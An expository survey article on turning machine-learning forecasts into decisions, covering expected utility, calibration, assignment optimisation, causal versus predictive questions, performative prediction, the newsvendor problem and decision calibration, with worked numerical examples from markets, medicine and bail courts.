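# From prediction to decision: optimisation, planning and preference aggregation with learned models

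## What a predictor gives and what a decision needs

Data-driven decision making uses models fitted to data to choose actions, such as which patients get a hip replacement, which route a van takes or how much bread a shop orders. A statistical model estimates something that nobody has observed yet, and a procedure then uses that estimate to pick an action. Machine learning has concentrated on the first step. Methods for picking the action come from older fields, chiefly decision theory (the study of rational choice), operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation) and economics.

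Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, distinguishes predictive modelling, which addresses the question "What will happen?", from prescriptive modelling, which addresses "How to make something happen?" A good answer to one question may not answer the other.

### Forecasts and their scores

A predictor is a model, fitted to data, that takes what its user knows about a case (the weekday, the weather, last month's takings) and outputs an estimate or a probability for something not yet observed. Developers fit it by searching a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest training loss, which measures how far a model's outputs are from the recorded outcomes. The usual loss for quantities is squared error. If a market stall earns $500, forecasts of $450 and $550 each score 50 × 50 = 2,500.

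Developers then check the fitted model on data they held back. The economist Susan Athey describes good fit on that data as the primary goal of standard machine learning. According to *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019), the main assumptions behind this approach are that cases are independent and that new cases follow the same pattern as old ones.

Such a score does not depend on what anyone will do with the forecast. One predictor can therefore serve many users, and researchers can choose a prediction method before they consider how to act on its forecasts. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), they have commonly done this, choosing a method by some measure of predictive quality with no particular decision in mind and picking the thresholds for acting on it afterwards.

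### The expected-utility rule

To get from a forecast to a choice, a decision-maker needs a list of possible actions and a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how good that outcome is for a given person or decision-maker. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and a dry walk with free hands has utility 10. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

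Now change only the utilities, to 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for the dry walk with free hands. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order and the chance of rain is still 60%. But leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4, and the better choice flips. So a forecast plus a ranking of outcomes is too little to go on. The rule also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. (The scale itself is free: multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the choice.)

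Money is an imperfect measure of utility, as Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738. He imagined a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. The average prize is 10,000, so a rich man should buy it. A poor man should not, because the ducats he would give up matter more to him than the ones he might win.

The probability in the formula is the probability of an outcome given the action. Carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains, but many actions do change the outcome being forecast, and a forecast based on past records may then be the wrong probability to use.

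### Trusting a probability

The rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Probabilities are safe to act on when they are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at probability p happen in a share p of cases. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for anyone who acts on a perfectly calibrated predictor as if it were the best possible one. The first, "no surprises", is that the average result equals the result the forecasts led the user to expect. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the same forecasts into actions would have done better on average.

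The umbrella example illustrates both guarantees and what happens without them. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, but a predictor gives a 40% chance of rain every morning. With the original utilities, the walker expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from leaving the umbrella at home. The walker therefore leaves it and averages 4, when carrying it every day would have brought 5.

Calibration protects the user from false confidence, but it adds no information. A predictor that outputs 60% every morning is perfectly calibrated in this climate, and the walker who relies on it carries the umbrella daily and averages 5. A predictor that outputs 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one is also calibrated, and with it the walker averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that a predictor that ignores everything about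 the case at hand and repeats the long-run average can still be calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge that real predictors can't be perfectly calibrated, so they study approximate versions of calibration.

### Three stalls and three pitches

The walker had one choice to make, and it affected nobody else's. Many decisions are bundles of smaller choices that compete for the same thing. Take a town that must place three market stalls on three pitches, one stall to each, and has a forecast of the daily profit of every stall at every pitch:

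| Stall | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | $500 | $200 |
| B | $550 | $300 | $200 |
| C | $400 | $350 | $300 |

The town wants the highest total profit, so total profit is its objective, the quantity a decision-maker wants to make as large or as small as possible. The rule of one stall per pitch is a constraint, a limit that every allowed decision must respect.

In the table, every stall does best at North. Putting all three there would bring in $1,550 on paper, but the constraint doesn't allow it. An obvious alternative is to assign the stalls in turn, giving each the best location still available. A gets North, B gets South, and C gets East, for a total of $600 + $300 + $300 = $1,200.

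With three stalls there are only six possible assignments, so the town can simply list them:

| North | South | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | C | $1,350 |
| A | B | C | $1,200 |
| A | C | B | $1,150 |
| B | C | A | $1,100 |
| C | A | B | $1,100 |
| C | B | A | $900 |

The best assignment puts A at South, B at North and C at East. It earns $150 a day more than choosing in turn, using the same forecasts. Although A would earn more than B at North, A loses only $100 by moving to South, while B would lose $250. The best assignment therefore depends on the gap between a stall's profit at one pitch and its profit at the alternative, which in turn depends on where the other stalls go.

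All three stalls happen to rank the pitches in the same order, so letting them choose in turn can produce any assignment in the list. The town can receive anything from $900 to $1,350, depending on the order in which they choose. Listing every assignment soon becomes impractical, because ten stalls and ten pitches allow 3,628,800 of them.

The forecasts are averages, which are enough for this objective. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the general result that when the objective is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities, only their expected values affect which action is best. If B's $550 at North is the average of $900 on dry days and $200 on wet days, which are equally common, this variation does not lower the town's expected total. But a council that worries about whether B can cover a daily rent of $250 needs the probability of a wet day, which the $550 figure does not contain.

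Using total profit as the objective is a choice, and A's owner might object to it, because A makes $100 a day less than if A had chosen first, while B makes $250 more. Adding up the dollars treats a dollar as worth the same whoever earns it. If utility measures each person's own preferences, as most decision theorists now think it does, there is no obvious common scale for checking whether that is true.

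### Measuring the error that matters

Forecasts will be wrong, and how much an error matters depends on whether it changes the choice. Decision loss measures how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best action available under the true values. In the market, it is the true total of the best assignment minus the true total of the one the town picked. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) builds a training method around a loss of this kind.

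Suppose the figures in the stall table are true, and two forecasters try to predict them. The first predicts every figure $100 too high. The average squared error is 10,000, but every assignment's forecast total rises by the same $300, so the town still picks the best assignment and the decision loss is zero. The second forecaster gets eight figures right but predicts $390 instead of $550 for B at North. The average squared error is only about 2,844, but the best assignment now appears to bring in $1,190, so the town chooses the $1,200 alternative and earns $150 a day less than it could have.

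Liu also concludes that, for decision problems in general, smaller prediction errors need not lead to better decisions. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) examines how transplant systems use survival predictions to allocate lungs, livers and kidneys, and concludes that the current mechanisms cannot guarantee better outcomes than random selection. This does not mean that they do as badly as chance.

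### The argument that decisions come next

Several researchers have argued that decisions are the next task for machine learning after prediction. They mean rather different things by it.

In the abstract of a 2017 *Science* article on policy, Athey wrote of "a number of gaps between making a prediction and making a decision". Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports one of her examples, hip replacement. A predictor can identify patients who will probably die soon of something else and should not have the operation. Ranking the remaining patients by how much they would benefit is a harder problem, which the same forecast does not solve. Athey later listed other questions that arise when a forecast is used in practice, including whether people can interpret the model, whether it treats groups fairly, whether it stays accurate as conditions change, and whether people can game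 it. She grants that prediction is often a large part of an allocation problem.

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the gap as one between a single decision and many. In his lecture slides *Machine Learning* (2018), he sorted the field's successes into generations: back-office tasks such as fraud detection in the 1990s, recommendation systems and social media in the 2000s, then speech and image recognition. He called the fourth, which was still emerging, "decisions and markets". He argued that a system can safely recommend the same film to everyone, but not the same restaurant or street, because those are scarce and fill up, as North does in the stall market. Jordan proposed creating markets in which restaurants bid for customers. The three-stall town doesn't need a market, because a single office holds all nine forecasts and can work out the answer.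 The case for a market is stronger when no office holds them all. In a 2020 interview with the Center for Data Innovation, *5 Qs for Dr. Michael I. Jordan*, he complained that recent AI work had mostly dealt with a single agent deciding in a limited environment.

Hüllermeier begins with how the data for prediction and decision differ. A forecaster can eventually check a forecast against the weather, which doesn't depend on the forecast. A patient has no "true" therapy plan in that sense, and nobody can establish the best one afterwards, because that would require knowing how the patient would have fared under every alternative. The town has a mild form of this problem, since each market day reveals only the three profits for the assignment it chose and leaves the other six hidden. Past decisions are therefore weak training material, and they also reflect the habits of whoever made them. Hüllermeier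 adds that decisions often have many interdependent parts, that time and computing power are limited, that a system should detect when its uncertainty is too high to act, and that good average performance can come at a minority's expense. He wants a broader decision theory as the foundation. The classical version takes utilities and probabilities as given, but in his setting a model has to learn both and may get both wrong.

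Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, widens the argument to AI as a whole. Jordan holds that emerging AI systems resemble a market more than a chatbot or a personal secretary, because they link many people and machines with their own goals and private information. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it does little when a seller knows the true figures and has a reason to withhold them. Jordan proposes blending computing, statistics and economics in the design of the algorithms themselves. He illustrates this programme with examples and acknowledges, with the words "We are winging it", that the field is far from a settled theory.

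Almost all of these ideas are old. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* traces expected utility back through Frank Ramsey, Vilfredo Pareto and Bernoulli to Blaise Pascal. Jordan (2022), in *Inferential Thinking, Computational Thinking, and Economic Thinking*, dates work spanning statistics, computation and economics to the 1940s, and names David Blackwell, John von Neumann and Ken Arrow. But few people followed Blackwell in working across these fields. In slides on the American Statistical Association's site, Jordan calls the links between statistics and microeconomics limited, with little statistics in game theory and little economics in statistics.

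Only the combination of prediction and optimisation is new. In operations research, *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) credits Dimitris Bertsimas and Nathan Kallus with formalising in 2020 the two-stage procedure that the town followed, which is to predict the unknown quantities from data and then solve the optimisation problem as if the predictions were true.

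## Checking that the forecast answers the decision's question

A predictor fitted to past records gives the probability of each outcome under the actions people took, which may not be the probability that the expected-utility rule needs. Optimising does not correct this mismatch, so it helps to check beforehand whether the action changes the outcome, whether the forecast itself changes it, and whether anyone wants the quantity that the predictor estimates.

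### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions that depend on rain. Someone who sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Someone who faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know how much the dance would change that chance.

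Write x for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x)

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. Its size depends on Y (an umbrella is more useful in the rain), so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂x, the effect of the action on the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for the rain dance if we ignore the effort of dancing.

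Like Athey, Kleinberg and colleagues use hip replacement as their real example, along with knee replacement, among older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Because recovery takes months, the operation is futile for a patient who dies within the year. They fitted a predictor to 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. In the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery, against about 4% of all patients. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may cause those. They then simulated giving the highest-risk group's operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk instead. Across Medicare this would avoid 10,512 futile operations and free $158 million a year, but it would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

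This is an umbrella problem only if patients who live equally long also gain about equally from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of a difference, such as doctor visits for joint pain, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted risk. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object that a patient can survive the year and still have severe complications, and that the rule turns away almost four people for each futile operation it prevents. Kleinberg and colleagues think umbrella problems are common, but Wang and colleagues write that they have not come across any in which the best intervention could be found without causal modelling.

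### Who is at risk and who would benefit

The mistake is easiest to make when an organisation has limited help to give. It trains a predictor to find the people most at risk and helps them first, but the help may not change the outcome for those people. For example, a student may look certain to drop out because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that.

Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the help and Y(0) the outcome without it. The expected benefit for people with recorded features x is

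E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Ranking people by risk uses only Y(0), the outcome without the intervention. Suppose a college can remind 100 students to file a form. In one group of 100, 10 would file without a reminder and 12 would with one. In another group of 100, 50 would file without a reminder and 62 would with one. Reminding the first group, which is at greater risk of not filing, produces 2 extra forms, while reminding the second produces 12.

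*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment in which the City University of New York reminded randomly chosen students to renew their financial aid. Over 53,000 students took part in all. In 2017 the reminders raised filing by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Choosing the students least likely to file was a very poor way to use the reminders. Students with a middling likelihood of filing responded best, and the researchers estimate that reminding the right half of the students would have kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

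The forecast was still useful, because direct estimates of each student's benefit were noisy. A simple model that derived the benefit from the predicted chance of filing did better than a more flexible causal model. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) gives conditions under which ordinary predictive scores correctly rank people by benefit, and reports advertising data in which those scores did better than direct estimates. A risk score may therefore rank people by benefit well, badly or in reverse order, and finding out which usually requires data on outcomes with and without the help.

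### What past records leave out

Historical records often contain both actions, but comparing them directly can mislead, because people had reasons for acting as they did. Confounding occurs when something influences both the action and the outcome. Here a hospital has given a treatment mostly to its sicker patients:

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
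| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 59 of 100 (59%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

The treatment helps severe patients by 20 percentage points and mild ones by 5, an average of 12.5 over these 200 people, but the bottom row makes it look harmful. Wang and colleagues recount a real case in which a predictor of hospital readmission associated asthma with lower risk because hospitals had been sending asthma patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Anyone who used that predictor to decide who could do without intensive care would have picked the asthma patients, whose risk was lower because they received it.

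Comparing severe cases with severe and mild with mild works here because the records include severity. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists three general conditions for such a comparison. The records must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, which fails if, say, a judge reacted to a defendant's manner. Every kind of case must have had some chance of each action. And one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. That last assumption is doubtful in the stall market, where a stall's takings may depend on its neighbour. Choosing actions at random ensures the first condition, which is why experiments are such strong evidence.

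Often the records have a worse problem than confounding, because they contain no outcomes for one of the actions. A bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people are trying to improve.

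A judge sees 100 defendants whose files look identical, releases 60 and jails the other 40. Six of those released miss their court date, so a predictor fitted to the released defendants gives everyone a 10% risk. If the judge chose whom to jail more or less arbitrarily, that estimate is about right. But if the judge was responding to something outside the files, such as a threat made in the courtroom, perhaps 12 of the 40 would have failed to return, which would make the true rate 18%. Because the outcomes for the 40 are unobserved, the data are consistent with any rate from 6% to 46%. Inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to cases whose outcomes were less likely to be recorded, can correct for differences recorded in the files but not for the threat.

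Differences between judges help researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, studied courts that assigned cases to judges at random, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in court. Random assignment means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the behaviour of those whom a lenient judge releases shows how some of those whom a strict judge jails would have behaved. Nobody observes what would have happened to defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for them.

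### When the forecast changes the outcome

A traffic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts by sending drivers down other roads. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. This can happen because people change their details to get a better score, but it also happens when everyone is honest.

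Let θ stand for a predictor's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the predictor itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A predictor's settings affect both its loss on a given set of data and the data themselves, but ordinary training ignores the second effect. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower loss on the data produced by using it, so retraining on those data changes nothing. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a predictor's expected loss on the data its own use produces.

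A hypothetical town publishes a turnout forecast before each local vote. People who expect a crowd stay at home, so turnout in per cent equals 100 minus half the published forecast. After each vote the town retrains, which here means publishing the latest turnout as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 100, turnout is 50, and the next three turnouts are 75, 62.5 and 68.75. Turnout settles near 66.7, where it matches the forecast, and each round halves the remaining gap.

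If people react more strongly, so that turnout is 100 minus one and a half times the forecast, a forecast of 50 brings a turnout of 25. Retraining on each new result then brings turnouts of 62.5 and 6.25. The swings grow until turnout reaches zero, after which it alternates between 0 and 100. A forecast of 40 would come true, but retraining moves the forecast away from 40 unless it starts there.

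Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the predictor's settings change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope changes. For squared error in the turnout example, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The first town (ε = 0.5) meets this condition and the second (ε = 1.5) doesn't. A forecaster who doesn't know ε can estimate it by varying the published forecast and observing the response.

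The stable turnout forecast is also optimal, because its error is zero. When outcomes are partly random, a stable forecast may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. If, for example, heads comes up with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when the forecaster announces q, then announcing 75% is stable, because heads comes up 75% of the time. The average squared error is 0.1875. Announcing 83.3% gives a slightly lower error of 0.1833, even though heads comes up only 76.7% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable predictors can be far from optimal, and develop methods for reducing performative risk directly.

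A predictor can be optimal and still lead to harmful decisions, because "optimal" in the coin example refers only to prediction error, not to whether heads is good for anyone. Imagine a cancer for which 40% of patients survive two years with a harsh treatment and 10% without it. A predictor trained while everyone got the treatment gives patients a 40% chance. Doctors decide that the treatment isn't worth its side effects if the predicted chance of survival is below 50%, so they stop offering it, and survival falls to 10%. Retraining lowers the forecast to 10%, which seems to confirm the decision. The new predictor is stable and perfectly calibrated, but 30 more patients in every 100 die within two years than would have died with the treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* studies such cases in medicine and concludes that attention should move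 from predictive performance to changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

### When the target is a stand-in

A predictor can answer the right kind of question about the wrong quantity. Developers need a target that somebody has recorded, and what their clients care about is often not on record. Wang and colleagues compare the two for systems in use, including these:

| System | What matters | What it predicts | What the forecast decides |
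|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court | Release and bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Entry to a care programme |

Hospitals collect cost data to bill insurers, so the data is readily available. But of two equally sick patients, one may cost $8,000 a year and the other $3,000 because the second has trouble getting to a doctor. Ranking patients by predicted cost, even with perfect forecasts, will put the $8,000 patient first, though the other needs help at least as much.

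This mismatch is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise against what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. Another is the gap between forecasting and intervening. They add that the people a system is used on often differ from those in its training data. Some courts use a bail score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to develop it. Lives are also hard to predict. The health-records company Epic advertised a sepsis predictor with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, so guessing gets 0.5.

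The remaining objections concern fairness, appeals and gaming. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect score will wrongly flag a larger share of the people who would not reoffend in one group than in the other. Proper appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that developers promise. People also change their behaviour to get whatever a system rewards.

Wang and colleagues checked eight consequential systems against all seven objections and found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and suggest alternatives that include simple public priority categories and lotteries among qualified applicants. The evidence varies in strength. For the life-insurance system Velogica, the evidence for all seven objections is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute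 partly to companies' secrecy. They also accept that systems need less justification when the stakes are low, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

### Comparing the predictor with the people it would replace

Most of these objections also apply to human decision-makers. Judges work from unrepresentative experience, can't see the future and are hard to audit. Defenders of prediction therefore argue that algorithms should be compared with existing decisions. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The study's simulations suggested that following the algorithm could cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculate that algorithms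 in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education offer a "free lunch", meaning large benefits at no net public cost. They conclude that this justifies more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily wide adoption.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised field trial in a court. It analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to about 75%, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it.

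Random assignment avoided the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 100 defendants, of whom the same unknown number N would behave well if released without bail. The judge releases 60 of those N defendants without bail in the first half and 66 in the second, and so wrongly imposes bail on N − 60 people in the first half and N − 66 in the second. Nobody knows either number, but the second is 6 lower than the first whatever N is.

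The trial tested a different tool from the one in the simulations, so it does not refute them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible model for the purpose, while the PSA adds up points for nine factors and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. That formula includes the local tolerance for risk, so some of the harshness may come from where officials set the cut-off. Still, a field trial provides better evidence than a simulation about what happens when judges receive scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most. They also report a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked.

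Results outside the courts are just as mixed. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics of predictive optimisation, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points. An early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin had little or no effect. In an older trial, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations based on the estimated effect of each job programme, even though that was the right thing to estimate.

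A method can also build in the comparison with existing decisions. Some resettlement agencies predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then choose the placements with the highest predicted total employment. Lee et al. (2025), in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, show that for some groups of refugees this could lead to less employment than the agency's old placements did. They take a past group whose placements and jobs are on record, and change the predictions as little as possible so that the best plan under them would do no worse than the old one. They then train a second model to make similar corrections for new groups, whose outcomes aren't yet known. In simulations with synthetic refugee data, this made harmful plans less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that a new group will do at least as well as under the old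 placements.

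## Turning one forecast into one choice

A forecast of tomorrow's demand usually gives several possible values with a probability for each. The objective and the constraints determine whether the decision-maker needs the average, a percentile, the probability of crossing a threshold, or the whole distribution.

### When the average is enough

The town in the stall market could plan with average profits alone, and Liu gives the proof in one line. Let c be the list of unknown quantities (the nine profits), x what the forecaster knows, and w the decision, here a list with a one for each pairing of stall and pitch that the town uses and a zero for the rest. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives the total profit, c·w. Then

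E[c·w | x] = E[c | x]·w

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The plan with the highest expected total is therefore the one that looks best when the town treats the averages as certain. This holds even if all the stalls have their bad days together.

The proof works only if the objective is linear in the unknowns, meaning a weighted sum of them, and the decision-maker knows the constraints. Suppose a farm sends 80 or 120 crates with equal chance, and the van holds 100. The average load of 100 crates fits in the van, but the actual load is too big half the time.

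Averages also mislead when part of the decision can be made later, with more information. Suppose the motorway takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal chance and the back road always takes 30. A driver who hears a traffic report before setting off can take the motorway when it is clear and the back road when it isn't, which takes 25 minutes on average. Both roads average 30 minutes, so a comparison of those averages would wrongly treat the report as worthless.

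### How much to order

The standard example of a nonlinear cost is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much of a perishable product to stock before knowing the demand. Suppose a café buys cakes for $3 each, sells them for $10 and throws away any it doesn't sell. Demand will be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 cakes with equal probability, so average demand is 60.

| Cakes ordered | Expected sales | Expected profit |
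|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | $140 |
| 40 | 36 | $240 |
| 60 | 48 | $300 |
| 80 | 56 | $320 |
| 100 | 60 | $300 |

Ordering the average earns $20 less than ordering 80. It also earns less than the 60 × $7 = $420 that a café would expect if it took 60 as certain.

To see why 80 is best, consider one more cake. It costs $3 and brings in $10 if somebody wants it, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 0.3. For the cakes from 61 to 80 that chance is 0.4, and each adds $1 to expected profit. For those from 81 to 100 it is 0.2, and each loses $1. If F(w) is the chance that demand is at most w, the best order is

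w* = F⁻¹((price − cost) / price)

Here the fraction is 0.7, so the café should order the 0.7 quantile, the smallest quantity that covers demand at least 70% of the time. Sixty cakes cover demand 60% of the time, and 80 cakes cover it 80% of the time.

The café needs only one number from the forecast to order cakes, though not the average, but one number may not be enough for several products. Suppose every customer also wants a pie, which costs $7 and sells for $10. The best pie order is the 0.3 quantile, which is 40. The café would never order 80 cakes and 40 pies if it treated a single figure for the number of customers as certain. Liu reports that Er and Liu found multi-product problems in which no point forecast of the demands leads to the best decision. In such cases the decision-maker generally has to estimate the whole distribution, and optimising over it can take a lot of computing.

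### Acting above a threshold

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to cover a crop against frost. Covering it costs C and prevents a loss L, which otherwise occurs with probability p. The grower pays C for certain by acting and pL on average by waiting, so the rule is to act when

p > C / L

L is only the loss that acting would avoid. If frost would do $800 of damage and the cover would prevent $500 of it, L is $500. With a cost of $100, the threshold is then 0.2. (The café followed the same rule when it ordered another cake if the chance of selling it exceeded 3/10.)

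Suppose the forecast is 0.15 and the true rate is 0.25. The grower doesn't act and loses 0.25 × $500 = $125 on average, $25 more than the cover would have cost. A forecast of 0.45 would be twice as far from the truth but would add no cost, because the grower would rightly act. The 0.15 forecast also doesn't harm a neighbour whose threshold is 0.3, because waiting is the right choice at both 0.15 and 0.25. It harms only people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true rate. A forecaster with one known client can therefore concentrate on that client's threshold, for instance by training the predictor on decision loss, while a public forecaster has to consider everyone's thresholds.

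### One forecast for many users

*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) studies a forecaster who broadcasts one forecast to users with different utilities and constraints. Each user best-responds, meaning they choose the action that would be best if the forecast were true. If the forecast lists a probability for every outcome, expected utility is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so the one-line proof applies to anyone who maximises expected utility. For example, the café can use the probabilities of the five demand levels for both cakes and pies.

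The true probabilities are out of reach, so researchers ask how much a user loses by trusting imperfect ones. Regret is how much better the user could have done in hindsight by following some simple alternative. External regret compares the user's choices with the best single action. Swap regret compares them with the best rule for replacing each action by another:

swap regret = max over φ of Σ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)]

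where aₜ is the action on day t, yₜ the outcome, u the utility and φ a rule that assigns a replacement to every action. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, explain it with a commuter who looks back at the days on which she took one route and asks whether another would have been faster on those same days. With made-up travel times in minutes:

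| Days | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days on which she took A | 30 | 25 | 60 |
| 50 days on which she took C | 40 | 50 | 30 |

She spent 3,000 minutes on the road. The same route every day would have taken at least 3,500, so she has no external regret. But her swap regret is 250 minutes, because B would have saved five minutes on each of the 50 days she took A.

Users who best-respond to perfectly calibrated forecasts have no swap regret, and only perfectly calibrated forecasts guarantee this for every possible decision. But *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, 2025) proves that when there are many possible outcomes, the number of rounds a forecaster needs can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε, where ε is the calibration error allowed per round. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker properties that still protect users.

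**Decision calibration** requires forecasts to be right on average over the cases in which a given user takes a given action. Suppose a forecaster announces 5% on half the days and 15% on the other half, when the true rate is always 10%. These forecasts are not calibrated, but the grower with a threshold of 0.2 never acts on them and loses nothing, because they average the true 10% over all those days. A neighbour who can prevent a $500 loss for $40 has a threshold of 0.08, so the neighbour fails to act on the 5% days and loses an average of $10 on each. Decision calibration therefore protects only the users, or kinds of user, that the forecaster planned for.

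*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that when the property holds only up to an error of ε, a user has at most 2L|A|ε of swap regret, where |A| is the number of actions and L here limits how fast utility changes with the outcome. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that best-responding is then also the right policy for a cautious user who plans for the worst case the guarantee allows. According to *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Wu, 2025), the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the dimension of the outcome. The obstacle is computation, because measuring decision calibration can take time exponential in the number of outcomes, even for users with two actions (*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, 2025).

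**U-calibration** gives a weaker guarantee, but it covers users the forecaster knows nothing about. Each user has low regret compared with acting on the best constant forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Publishing the running average can fail to achieve this. Suppose it rains whenever that average is at or below one half and stays dry otherwise. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds 50% is then wrong every day, while carrying it every day would be right about half the time. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, solve this by adding random noise to the running average, little enough to keep the squared error low as well.

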